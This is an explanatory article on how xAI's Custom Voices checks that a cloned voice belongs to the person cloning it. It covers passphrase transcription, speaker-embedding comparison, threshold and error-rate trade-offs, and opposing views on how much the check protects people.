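# How xAI's Custom Voices checks that a cloned voice belongs to the person cloning it

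## What xAI launched in May 2026

Custom Voices is a feature of the Grok API, which lets outside developers use the AI company xAI's models in their own programs. It turns a short recording of a person into a synthetic voice that sounds like that person and can speak any text. Before xAI creates the voice, the user has to pass a check that is supposed to make sure the voice is their own.

xAI's own answer is an unqualified yes. In its launch announcement, SpaceXSI's *Custom Voices*, the company assures users that "you can't clone someone else's voice". (xAI's pages now carry the name SpaceXSI, because the company became SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Gizmodo (2026) reported, and Elon Musk announced a further change in October, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).)

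### The product and its limits

SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026) list 1 May 2026 as the launch date for Custom Voices. Press coverage, including The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature*, followed a day later.

Most users create a voice in the console, xAI's website for developers, by reading a passphrase aloud and recording about a minute of natural speech. Software checks the words of the passphrase, then compares the speaker's voice with the one in the longer recording. If both checks succeed, the clone is ready in under two minutes. xAI gives it an eight-character identifier, which developers can use in requests wherever they could use a stock xAI voice.

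Two kinds of service accept the identifier. In text-to-speech, the developer sends text and gets back audio in the cloned voice. In speech-to-speech, which xAI called its Voice Agent API at launch, a program listens to a caller and answers aloud in that voice. The current speech-to-speech model, which the company released on 14 October 2026, replies in under a second, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026).

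xAI charges nothing extra for cloned voices. Developers pay the ordinary rates, which in June 2026 stood at $15 per million characters of text and five cents per minute of live conversation on the product page, SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice*. A one-minute spoken message runs to roughly a thousand characters, so it costs a cent or two. Whatever holds back misuse of the feature, it is not the price.

The remaining limits are in the developer documentation, SpaceXSI's *Custom Voices*, which the company last updated on 15 October 2026. A team of developers can keep 30 cloned voices by default and may ask for more. No other customer can use a team's voices. The feature is available only in the United States, excluding Illinois, which has an unusually strict law on biometric data such as voiceprints. The version of the documentation from the launch, five months earlier, set the same limits and excluded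 the same places.

xAI is less consistent about the length of the recording. In its announcement, it mentions a few seconds of audio in one place and about a minute in another. In its documentation, it recommends 90 to 120 seconds, warns that clips under 30 seconds may lack detail, and caps the recording at 120 seconds. Only customers on xAI's Enterprise plan can have a program send in audio files directly, and those files have no minimum length. The recommended length is therefore meant to improve the clone's quality. Requiring, say, half an hour of clean studio speech would by itself protect most people, since few strangers could get such a recording of them. Custom Voices has no such requirement, so the protection has to come from the check.

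Cloning is for customers who want a particular person's voice. Anyone who just wants a pleasant voice can use one of the more than 80 stock voices, in 28 languages, that xAI added to the console at the same time. The announcement's examples of cloning include podcasters who narrate in their own voice without re-recording every line, companies that want a recognisable voice on the support line, a chief executive's keynote in several languages, game characters, and people who have lost the ability to speak. In several of these cases, the person making the clone would normally not be the person whose voice is cloned, which makes the check harder to design than if people used the tool only on themselves.

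### How a minute of speech becomes a voice

Speech synthesis is decades old, but for most of that time a new voice was hard to make. Early systems stitched together fragments of one speaker's speech, so each new voice needed its own large database of recordings. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, trace how neural networks changed this, from Google's WaveNet in 2016, which generated lifelike sound waves directly, to systems such as VALL-E in 2023, which could imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio.

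Such systems need so little audio because developers have already trained the model on recordings of many other speakers. From these recordings, the model learns how written text corresponds to speech in general, including how vowels follow consonants and where a sentence rises and falls. The short sample only has to supply information about whose voice to produce.

In the typical design that Sun and colleagues describe, a network called the speaker encoder reduces the sample to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. The trained speech model takes in this embedding with the new text and produces a description of the text spoken in that voice; engineers say that the embedding "conditions" the model. The description is often a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. A component called the vocoder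 then turns the description into a sound wave that a loudspeaker can play. The process doesn't depend on the words in the original sample, so the clone can speak sentences that the person never spoke.

xAI's announcement and documentation do not describe the model behind Custom Voices. The turnaround of under two minutes at least fits a design of this sort, in which a new voice does not require training a new model. The recording advice in the documentation also gives a fair idea of how much passes from sample to clone. Someone who sounds as though they are reading a script will get a voice that always sounds that way. Echo from hard walls ends up in the clone, and so does the hum of an air conditioner. Customers who want a support agent should record themselves handling support calls, greetings and hold messages included, because the model copies manner as well as timbre.

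Sun and colleagues note that speech models tend to drift toward the average of the voices in their training data, so a cloned voice may lose traits peculiar to the person. Researchers have measured whether listeners notice.

### How well clones pass with listeners

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 native English speakers living in the United States. They used the Instant Voice Cloning service of ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, and gave it only each speaker's first two recorded answers. They then had the clones repeat what the speakers had said in their other recordings, so that every real clip had a synthetic version with the same words. 604 people listened to the clips in two experiments.

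In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" every time. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, the median was 83%. To check that listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything, the researchers included pairs of real clips from different speakers. They made these pairs hard to tell apart by matching each speaker with the person in the collection whose speaker embedding was closest. The median listener called these pairs the same only 11% of the time.

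The clones were less convincing than real recordings. About 59% of listeners answered "same" for every pair of real recordings of one speaker, but only 27% did so for every pair that included a clone.

In the second experiment, another 300 listeners heard clips one at a time and said whether each was real or cloned. Half the clips were real, and listeners had heard two examples of each kind beforehand. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

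Earlier experiments reviewed by Barrington and colleagues put listeners' accuracy between 70% and 80%, but used clones from weaker, non-commercial systems. Later work is consistent with Barrington and colleagues' own results. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, from September 2025, found that listeners consistently tended to label voice clones as human, even though the clones were made with cheap tools and little audio. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

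These numbers may not carry over to Custom Voices. The clones in the Barrington study came from a different company's product, at least a year before xAI's launch. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners in the second experiment did better with longer ones. The listeners also did not know the speakers, and a daughter might well notice something in a clone of her mother that a stranger would miss. On the other hand, the participants gave the task their full attention and, in the second experiment, knew that some clips were fake, advantages that someone answering the phone at dinner does not have.

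Based on their results, Barrington and colleagues advise keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. This still gives the listener more audio to judge, but it was probably better advice when the typical cloned call was a recording, which could not answer questions as a live voice agent can.

If listeners cannot be relied on to notice a cloned voice, checks made when the clone is created matter a good deal. The study's example is the January 2024 robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Without Biden's involvement, a political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the audio with ElevenLabs, where instant cloning cost as little as $5 a month.

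### Presence, ownership and consent

A check made when someone creates a cloned voice could try to establish several different facts, and xAI's wording doesn't distinguish between them. The announcement says that reading the passphrase confirms the speaker's "intent and presence", then "your consent and presence", and elsewhere "your identity", while the process as a whole verifies that the user is "the voice owner". Three of these ideas need to be kept separate.

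*Presence* means that a living person is speaking into the microphone during the check, as opposed to a loudspeaker or a piece of software.

*Ownership* means that the reference recording, the longer sample from which xAI makes the clone, is of that same person's voice. This is not the property law sense of the word, nor the sense in xAI's documentation, where a finished voice is "owned by your team", meaning the customer's account.

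*Consent* means that the person understands what the cloning is and agrees to it. A stricter definition would also require them to agree to the particular use, since a customer who keeps the clone can keep generating new speech with it.

Any of the three can hold without the others. If a man reads the passphrase in his own voice but supplies a recording of his neighbour, he is present but the voice in the recording is not his. The comparison of the two recordings is meant to catch this. If an employee reads a sentence and talks for a minute because a manager asked for "a quick audio test", both steps of the check should succeed because she is present and the voice is hers, but she has not agreed to have it cloned.

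The check can also stop people from cloning their own voices. A woman who has lost her speech to illness may want her old voice back and have hours of home recordings to make it from. She owns the voice and consents to the cloning, but she cannot read a passphrase aloud. xAI's announcement offers Custom Voices to people in her position but also rules out cloning from "a pre-existing recording". In the console, then, the offer can only help people who make their clone while they can still speak.

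Other companies have handled consent as a separate step. OpenAI, which also lets developers create a custom voice from a recording, asks for a short reference sample and a separate consent recording.

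## How the two-step check works

OpenAI requires a separate consent recording, but Custom Voices does not, so the passphrase recording has to serve both as evidence of consent and presence and as one of the two recordings used in a voice comparison. According to SpaceXSI's launch announcement, speech-to-text software transcribes the passphrase and matches it to the expected words in real time, and another program then compares speaker embeddings of the two recordings.

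xAI has published little beyond those two sentences, but both steps rely on techniques that other companies and researchers have described in detail.

### Matching the words

The announcement includes a mock-up of the console screen with the passphrase "My voice is my key", which takes about two seconds to read aloud.

"Real time" means that the software transcribes speech as it arrives, rather than waiting for a complete file. xAI also sells live transcription to developers, and its documentation for that service, *Speech to Text*, gives an idea of how the passphrase step might work. The customer's program sends the sound in pieces of about a tenth of a second. The service can return provisional text roughly every half-second and may revise it as more sound arrives. After the speaker pauses, for 0.4 seconds by default, the service sends a final version. Someone reading a short phrase could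 therefore learn almost immediately whether the words matched. The term describes only the speed of the processing, and software can transcribe a recording as quickly as live speech.

The program then has to decide whether the transcript is close enough to the passphrase. Requiring an exact match would reject some honest users, because speech-to-text software makes mistakes, especially with accents that were rare in its training data. Developers usually measure the mismatch as a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words expected. "My voice is my key" has five words, so a single mistake gives an error rate of 20%. Any limit below 20% therefore allows no mistakes, and a limit of 20% or more allows at least one.

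Two settings in xAI's public transcription service could affect who passes the passphrase check, though xAI does not state whether the check uses either one. By default, the service leaves out fillers such as "um", which would help a hesitant reader pass. Developers can also give it a list of expected terms, which makes it more likely to transcribe speech as those terms. Listing the passphrase would help honest readers with unusual accents, but it would also cause the check to accept some readings that were slightly wrong.

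Passing this step shows that the audio contained the expected words, but not who spoke them, because speech-to-text software is meant to produce the same transcript whoever is talking. A user's neighbour could read the phrase and pass.

### Turning a voice into numbers

To compare the clips, the software has to return to the audio. It reduces each clip to a speaker embedding, the same kind of summary that cloning systems use to reproduce a voice.

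Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model*, explain how a common type of neural network makes an embedding. The software first converts the sound into a kind of spectrogram, with 80 frequency bands in their experiments. Layers of the network turn this into more abstract features. A pooling layer then combines the features from the whole clip into one summary, and a last layer maps that summary to the embedding. Their embeddings contain 256 numbers, while those of the system in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) contain 192.

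Pooling turns a two-second clip and a two-minute clip into lists of the same length, which the software can compare directly, but the lists are not equally reliable. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReDimNet2+* that shortening the input limits the evidence about the speaker. In Custom Voices, the list from the passphrase clip is probably the less reliable one. The clip may contain only a few vowels and consonants, while a reference recording of the recommended length covers most of the sounds of the language many times.

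The network learns which qualities of a voice to measure through training, without engineers specifying them. Leguillier and colleagues train theirs to assign each clip to one of the known speakers in a large collection. They then discard the final layer, which picks the speaker, and take the embedding from an earlier layer. To sort many speakers correctly whatever they are saying, the network needs features that differ between people and stay fairly stable within one person. Those features are also useful for people outside the collection. The individual numbers in the embedding usually have no simple meaning, so an engineer could not point to one of the 256 and call it pitch or accent.

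Borodin and colleagues trained their network on seven collections of speech, with 63,934 speakers and about 8,675 hours of recordings. They also altered about half of the training examples at random, for instance by adding noise, simulating the echo of a room or compressing the sound as a telephone network would. This teaches the network to disregard such differences, so that it can still recognize a person who changes phones.

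Console users will often make both recordings in one sitting with the same microphone, which should make it easier for honest users to get a high score than if they had to match a year-old recording from another device. A shared microphone and room may also slightly raise the score when the recordings come from two different people, if the network has not fully learned to ignore recording conditions.

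### Scoring a pair of recordings

The program now needs a measure of how alike two lists of numbers are. The most common approach uses the cosine of the angle between them, according to *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025). xAI does not state which measure it uses. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the formula is:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

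The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of each number in one list multiplied by the number in the same position in the other. The bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths means only direction counts, so doubling every number in a list leaves the score unchanged. The score can range from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the voices are more alike.

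Real embeddings are too long to work through by hand, but three invented ones with three numbers each show the procedure. Let *a* be (0.6, 0.8, 0), *b* be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and *c* be (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each has a length of 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the score is just the dot product:

- *a* and *b*: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- *a* and *c*: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

If the developer has set a threshold of 0.7, the program accepts *a* and *b* as the same speaker and refuses *a* and *c*.

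The 0.7 threshold is only an example. Different embedding models spread voices out differently, so the same two recordings can score high with one model and much lower with another. PatientDesk AI, a company that sells Turkish speech technology, uses the same two-step design as xAI for its most faithful clones. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's threshold is 0.45. That would accept both of the invented pairs, but it does not make the check lax. When the company tried it live with a different person reading the sentence, the score was only 0.20. If xAI published its threshold without naming its embedding model, readers could learn very little from the number about how strict the check is.

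### Choosing the threshold

Choosing a threshold is hard because some pairs from different speakers score higher than some pairs from the same speaker. People sound different when they are tired or have a cold, and some strangers sound alike.

Suppose a developer scores ten pairs of clips in which both clips come from one person, and gets 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.58. Ten pairs from different people score 0.74, 0.64, 0.57, 0.52, 0.48, 0.41, 0.35, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. One pair of strangers, at 0.74, scores higher than three of the genuine pairs, so every threshold makes some mistakes:

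| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs refused | Different-speaker pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false rejection rate is the share of same-speaker pairs that the system wrongly refuses. The false acceptance rate is the share of different-speaker pairs that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold can increase false rejections and reduce false acceptances, but never the reverse. To reduce both at once, the developer needs a better embedding model or better recordings.

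At a threshold of 0.65, the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate are both 10%. When the two rates are equal, their shared value is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it lets them rank systems by a single number without first agreeing on a threshold. Good systems have far lower equal error rates than this invented example.

Some developers also use the point of equal error as their threshold. *Enkidu* (2025), which presents a way to protect recordings against voice cloning, does this when testing whether a system still recognises a speaker. Developers find this threshold by scoring pairs of recordings whose speakers are known, calculating both error rates at every possible threshold, and choosing the one where the rates are closest.

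A threshold at the point of equal error is probably too lenient for a check on voice cloning. An honest user who is refused loses a minute and can read the phrase again, but a false acceptance can give someone a working copy of another person's voice. That is a reason to set the threshold higher, even though doing so would annoy more honest users.

How far above depends on how many impostors there are and how bad each mistake is. Researchers account for both with a detection cost, which Leguillier and colleagues report alongside the equal error rate. It weights each error rate by how often the system faces that kind of pair and how bad the mistake is. Suppose that 99 out of 100 users of the invented system are cloning their own voices. A company that wanted as few mistakes as possible would pick 0.55 from the table, because it would then refuse none of the 99. It would pick 0.75 only if it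 considered a false acceptance about 200 times as bad as a false rejection. Two companies with the same software could therefore choose very different thresholds, depending on how they weigh a smooth sign-up against harm to people who are not their customers.

### What repeated tries do

Both error rates apply to a single try. If the system accepts a fraction *p* of impostors' tries, and the tries are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is:

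1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the false acceptance rate were 1%, an invented figure, one try would fail 99% of the time. Thirty independent tries would all fail with a probability of 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 26%. That chance would be about 3% with three tries and about 63% with a hundred.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that tries are independent. If one person keeps reading the phrase and the software keeps comparing it with the same recording of someone else, the scores will be similar each time. A person whose voice is nothing like the recording may fail every time, while someone with a very similar voice may succeed quickly. The calculation fits better when the tries involve different pairs of voices. It still shows why a small false acceptance rate per try gives less protection when tries are unlimited.

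Retries also help honest users. If the system wrongly refuses 5% of genuine readings, only 0.25% of honest users would fail two independent tries. A company can therefore set a stricter threshold and let people try two or three times before it stops them.

xAI's limit of 30 cloned voices per team should not be mistaken for a limit on tries. In the developer documentation, SpaceXSI applies it to finished voices, and a team that reaches it can delete a voice to make room for another.

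### Both recordings come from the same user

Ordinary speaker verification software compares a new recording with one that the operator already trusts. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (Gerstner, 2026) describes two phases. During enrolment, the system makes an embedding from a recording of a known user. Later, when someone claiming to be that user supplies a new recording, the system compares it with the enrolled one. A bank might enrol a customer's voice at a branch after looking at her passport, and check it when she phones. A match connects the caller to the woman with the passport because the bank knows where the first recording came from.

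As xAI describes it, Custom Voices has no earlier recording to compare against. The same user supplies both the passphrase clip and the reference recording, so a match shows that the two are consistent with each other, but not whose voice it is. Neither step compares the voice with a name, a document or a recording of a known person.

xAI does not necessarily need to know the user's name. If the aim is only that people clone their own voices, it is enough that the person at the microphone is the person in the reference recording. Working without enrolment also has practical advantages, since new users can start straight away and the company doesn't have to keep a database of voiceprints.

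The two steps strengthen each other. Without the passphrase, a user could supply two excerpts from the same celebrity interview, and the voices would match. The passphrase requires one recording to contain particular words, which the interview is unlikely to include. The comparison then requires the voice speaking those words to match the voice in the interview.

xAI's assurance that users cannot clone someone else's voice also depends on the passphrase being spoken live in the user's own voice. Neither matching the words nor comparing the embeddings tests this. Whether the passphrase clip is genuine matters much more in Custom Voices than in a bank's system, because the user provides both recordings being compared. At a bank, an impostor has to resemble a recording that the bank chose and keeps.

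### What xAI has not published

Neither the announcement nor the documentation names the embedding model or gives the threshold. xAI also gives no error rates for the passphrase step or the comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how often the check rejects honest users or accepts two different speakers as the same person. In their launch coverage, Social Media Today and The Decoder repeat xAI's description of the two steps without adding technical detail.

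xAI does not state how many times a user may fail before the console stops accepting attempts, or whether there is any such limit. The documentation's list of error codes has no entry for a wrong passphrase or a mismatch between voices, but the list covers requests that customers' programs send, and the console may handle failures in its own way.

It is also unclear whether the passphrase changes. The announcement shows "My voice is my key" twice, which could mean that everyone reads the same sentence or that the designers used one example. If the phrase never changes, one recording of a person saying it would remain useful for as long as xAI kept the phrase. If it changes with every attempt, a suitable recording is unlikely to exist already. Saygili and colleagues draw each sentence from about three million possible combinations and make it expire after 15 minutes.

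Finally, xAI does not mention anti-spoofing software, which tries to distinguish live human speech from replayed or synthetic speech. The two steps xAI describes leave that question open. The Turkish company has added a narrower safeguard. Its speech service refuses to synthesise any sentence it is currently using as a challenge, which stops people from producing the reading with the company's own product but not with someone else's.

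These omissions don't show that the components are missing. xAI may well vary the phrase, lock out users after a few failures and screen the audio for signs of replay. Companies often keep such details private because they can help an attacker, and a launch announcement is mainly a sales document. The Turkish company, however, publishes its error rates as well as its threshold. Its system refused 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of different-speaker pairs, although the company tested only 13 speakers.

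Customers could discover some of the missing facts by using the console, such as whether the phrase changes the next time. To measure the error rates, outsiders would have to recruit many volunteers who agreed to have their voices compared, run same-speaker and different-speaker pairs through the console, and count the mistakes. The results would apply only to the model and threshold in use during the test, and xAI could change either without telling anyone.

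## Three views of how much the check protects

There are no published error rates for the check, so the people who wrote about Custom Voices judged it from xAI's description or from cloning their own voices. xAI says the check stops people from cloning anyone but themselves. Sceptics expect it to stop some misuse but point out that nobody outside the company can tell how much. Others doubt that its effectiveness matters much, because someone xAI turns away can use another tool.

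### The case for xAI's claim

SpaceXSI says in its announcement that users cannot clone a voice from an existing recording and cannot clone somebody else's voice. The second claim largely follows from the first. If all the audio has to come from a person speaking into the microphone at that moment, users can submit only their own voice or, at best, an impression of someone else's.

xAI maintains this position on a later product page, *Clone your voice*, which states that "only you can clone your voice". But the same page invites customers to "upload a short recording or record directly in your web browser", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on existing recordings. xAI may have relaxed the rule after launch, or it may accept an uploaded file for the longer sample but still require the passphrase to be recorded live. Either way, the second claim would depend much more on the voice comparison,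 since an uploaded file could contain anyone's voice.

xAI's best argument is a comparison with the tick-box. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment from March 2025, found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited that finding in letters to voice companies two weeks before xAI's launch. She noted that most of the products relied on self-attestation, meaning that users only had to declare that they had the right to clone the voice.

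If a service asks only for a tick-box declaration, a fan who wants a film star's voice to read out jokes can tick the box falsely, upload an interview and finish in a minute. In Custom Voices, the interview alone should not pass the check, so the fan needs either the star's help or a way to produce the passphrase in the star's voice. Most people who try this on a whim would probably give up at that point.

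Two write-ups from the first days after launch support a version of this argument. Build Fast with AI's *xAI Voice Cloning API* (2026), a tutorial from a company that runs AI workshops, calls the check "a reasonable baseline safeguard" and meaningfully stricter than what some competitors do. Its author thinks the voice comparison is harder to get around than a checkbox but "won't stop all abuse". The FAQ in the same tutorial gives a flat "No" to whether someone can clone another person's voice. That answer follows xAI's description of the process, while the more cautious view is the author's own. The tutorial does not report any attempt to get a second person's voice past the check.

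Wheeler (2026) describes cloning his own voice in *xAI voice cloning API*, a blog post dated 4 May. He thought xAI had done "something smart" by making users respond live to its prompts, and concluded that cloning someone else's voice is "pretty hard".

His experience is decent evidence that an honest user can get through the check without much trouble, even with a poor microphone. He did not test whether an impostor can, so "pretty hard" is his reading of the design. It is also a weaker claim than xAI's "can't", because it could be true even if several impostors succeeded.

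Some coverage left out this difference. In *Musk's xAI rolls out voice cloning, bars cloning others' voices*, a brief for the news app Inshorts, Rajan (2026) stated as fact that the feature won't let users clone someone else's voice. The Decoder attributed the claim to xAI.

### What the sceptics doubted

Social Media Today accepted the idea behind the check, that the person whose voice is cloned has approved the use by speaking the phrase. But it wrote that the process "isn't foolproof" and that "it remains to be seen how that works in practice".

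The outlet also asked what happens to the recordings later, and how a business might use them after an employee leaves. Suppose a company asks a support agent to record her voice for its phone line. She knows what the recording is for, reads the phrase and passes the check. A year later she joins a competitor, but her old employer's phone line still answers in her voice. She might object to that, or to the clone saying new things she would never have agreed to say. Better speaker comparison would not help her, because the check correctly identified her and only verifies who is speaking when the company makes the clone.

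The AI app company Chatly noted that xAI had not published error rates, anti-spoofing details or results from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Chatly therefore regarded the security claims as untested by outside researchers.

Even if the system refused every non-matching voice in a test, the test would need many attempts to support a claim as strong as xAI's. Suppose the system refuses all *n* independent attempts. If the true false acceptance rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out values of *p* for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves rates up to roughly 3/*n*. After 300 refusals in a row, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 refusals in a row.

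No test could show that an impostor "can't" pass the check, because the upper bound on the success rate stays above zero however many attempts the check refuses. At most, xAI could publish that fewer than one in so many thousand attempts succeeded, for the kinds of attack the testers tried. The kinds of attack matter a good deal, because refusing three thousand strangers who read the phrase in their own voices would show almost nothing about whether the check would stop a determined impostor with a synthetic recording.

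Some of the scepticism is about xAI itself. Biometric Update's *Voice AI expands attack surface for speaker biometrics as APIs proliferate* appeared in April 2026, when xAI had just begun selling synthetic speech to developers, with five stock voices. The article argued that "Grok's record on nefarious use speaks for itself", referring to the fake nude images that people had made with Grok and posted on X. It expected the same users to see the potential of synthetic speech for fraud and mischief.

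Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which owns xAI, over that record in November 2026. The states allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its AI products, and Virginia's attorney general accuses it of letting Grok's creators "sideline consent to turn a profit".

These are allegations about images. They are a fair reason not to take this company's unverified safety claims on trust, but they are weak evidence about the voice check. Grok's image feature altered photographs of people without their consent, whereas Custom Voices launched with a check on the speaker.

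### No outside tests and no known incidents

Web and news searches in early December 2026, seven months after the launch, found no independent test of the check and no reported case of someone using Custom Voices to clone another person's voice without permission. The published commentary comes from the trade press, developers and software companies, not from security researchers who have examined the product. Forum threads and private chat groups are harder to search, so someone may have described an attempt there.

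One reason for the lack of tests is that xAI restricts voice cloning to the United States. The reviewer for TechStackups, a site that compares developer tools, rated xAI's voice service at least as good as any other they had tried, but could not try the cloning because of this restriction. Researchers in Europe or Asia face the same obstacle.

People have tested how good the clones sound. *xAI Grok Voice Clone vs. Google Voice Model*, by the software company MindStudio, describes a public blind test in which listeners heard a real voice and its Grok clone read the same passage. Thousands of people voted, and slightly more than half took the clone for the real person. The test used only one voice and one passage, so it is weak evidence even of quality. It doesn't show who can get past the check, but it does suggest that a clone made by someone other than the speaker would be convincing.

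The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that the check works. A father who gets a call in a clone of his son's voice usually can't tell which company's software produced it, so Custom Voices could be misused without anyone connecting the misuse to xAI. It is also easy to blame Custom Voices without enough evidence. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that researchers linked most of those attacks to Grok, but that doesn't show that the attacks used Grok's voice cloning feature.

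xAI itself is in a much better position to know. In her letter to ElevenLabs, Hassan asked how many users the company had caught trying to clone a voice without consent, and how many of them it had caught only after the clone existed. The same two numbers from xAI would settle more than any amount of outside commentary, although they would still leave out the impostors whom the company never noticed.

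### If other tools will do it anyway

Social Media Today also argued that the check makes little difference overall. It reasoned that AI tools will inevitably bring more deepfakes, so the feature adds no major new risk. It said verification might even improve safety, because a real person has to supply and approve the recording, but it still expected misuse.

The history supports the first part. Hassan's letters describe a manager at a British energy company who wired more than $240,000 in 2019, seven years before Custom Voices existed, after hearing a clone of his boss's voice. They also cite a 2025 finding by the security firm NCC Group that people with "even limited technical and financial means" could clone voices in real time.

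Suppose 100 people each try to clone someone's voice without permission, and the check refuses 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 go to another service and succeed there, there are 90 unauthorised clones instead of 100, so the check has prevented only 10% of the harm. If only 20 go elsewhere and succeed, there are 30 clones, and the same check has prevented 70%. The overall benefit can therefore depend more on how many people give up after being refused than on the check's error rate. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

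Some kinds of impostor are probably much more likely than others to give up. An organised fraud ring has a strong incentive to find another tool, and may have started with one that has no such check. A teenager who wants to prank a teacher may lose interest at the first refusal. So the view that the check changes little is more convincing for professional crime than for casual misuse, where xAI's case is strongest.

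The share also depends on what other companies do. Social Media Today thought the best realistic outcome was for all the big platforms to adopt some level of verification. Hassan asked whether companies require audio recorded in real time, whether the speaker has to read a unique script, and how companies make sure that audio submitted for verification is authentic. xAI's design does well on the first, at least as the company described it at launch, but the company has published nothing on the third. If most services had to meet standards on all three, the 90 people in the example would have fewer other services to use.

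These points are consistent with xAI's claim, which is about what people can do with its own product. Even if the check were perfect, fraudsters could switch to another service, so it could have little effect on the total number of voice clones.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what a spoken phrase proves. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a proposal from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, recommends that the speaker explicitly state that they consent to the cloning and name the model. It also recommends using a sentence the person has never said before, recorded directly through a microphone.

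xAI's later product page shows a different kind of phrase, made of six unrelated words: lantern, river, copper, meadow, harbor, pine. This suggests that the phrase now varies, which the launch announcement left unclear, and an old recording is unlikely to contain such a sequence. But a person can read out six nouns without learning that anyone is about to clone their voice. Hugging Face calls even its own design "not foolproof", since someone could generate the required sentence with another speech system.

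xAI already uses speaker comparison, which Hugging Face lists as a possible later addition. How much it adds depends on how reliable it is. The software only has to refuse ordinary strangers for the check to count as a reasonable baseline, but for xAI's claim to hold, it also has to refuse people who sound like the person in the recording and synthetic speech made to resemble that person.

Some customers may be able to skip the check. *Model Capabilities*, part of xAI's developer documentation, gives sample code for Enterprise customers, whose programs can upload audio files directly. Build Fast with AI assumed that the passphrase step comes first for these uploads too, but the request in its tutorial contains only a name, a language and an audio file. If Enterprise customers can skip the check, "only you can clone your voice" is true of the console at most.

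The sceptics and those who expect little change care about what happens after a voice is cloned, which xAI's claim does not cover. The support agent who changed jobs would want to know whether she can make her old employer delete the clone of her voice, and the father who got the call would want to know whether anyone can trace the audio to the account that made it.

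## Does reading a phrase aloud show that the speaker is present and willing?

In its launch announcement, SpaceXSI credits the passphrase with "verifying your consent and presence". How well a spoken phrase shows either depends a good deal on the words the speaker has to read.

### Why the words should be hard to predict

A phrase check keeps out existing recordings, such as podcast episodes, voicemails or social media videos, unless they contain the phrase.

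If software draws *k* words at random from a list of *N*, allowing repeats, there are *N*ᵏ possible phrases. The sample on xAI's later product page has six unrelated words. xAI has not published the length of its list, but a list of 1,000 words would allow 1,000⁶, or 10¹⁸, phrases. A podcaster who has published 500 hours of speech at 150 words a minute has said about 4.5 million words, which contain roughly 4.5 million runs of six words. Even if every run were a possible passphrase and no two were alike, the chance that her archive contained the phrase on the screen would be about 1 in 220 billion. The real chance is lower because people rarely list unrelated nouns in conversation.

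Randomness gives less protection against edited audio, because the podcaster has probably said most of the 1,000 words before, though not in that order. Hugging Face's "voice consent gate", proposed in October 2025, relies on a microphone partly to rule out manipulated earlier recordings.

Unless the audio was edited together from older recordings, an unpredictable phrase shows that it is new, because it had to be made after the words appeared. For most of the history of recorded sound, new audio of a person's voice was good evidence that they were there, because they had to speak to produce it. It no longer is, because voice cloning can generate new speech in their voice without them.

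### What a transcript leaves out

Speech-to-text software ignores how words were produced as well as who said them. Its developers want it to transcribe a voicemail, a television interview or a navigation system's directions as accurately as a person talking into the microphone. They therefore train it to disregard differences that a check for presence would need to detect, such as those between live and recorded speech or between human and synthetic speech.

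A loudspeaker playing the right six words produces the same correct transcript as a person reading them aloud. More accurate transcription doesn't help, because it makes the software more likely to accept the played audio. Synthetic speech may even do better than a nervous human reader, because it doesn't stumble.

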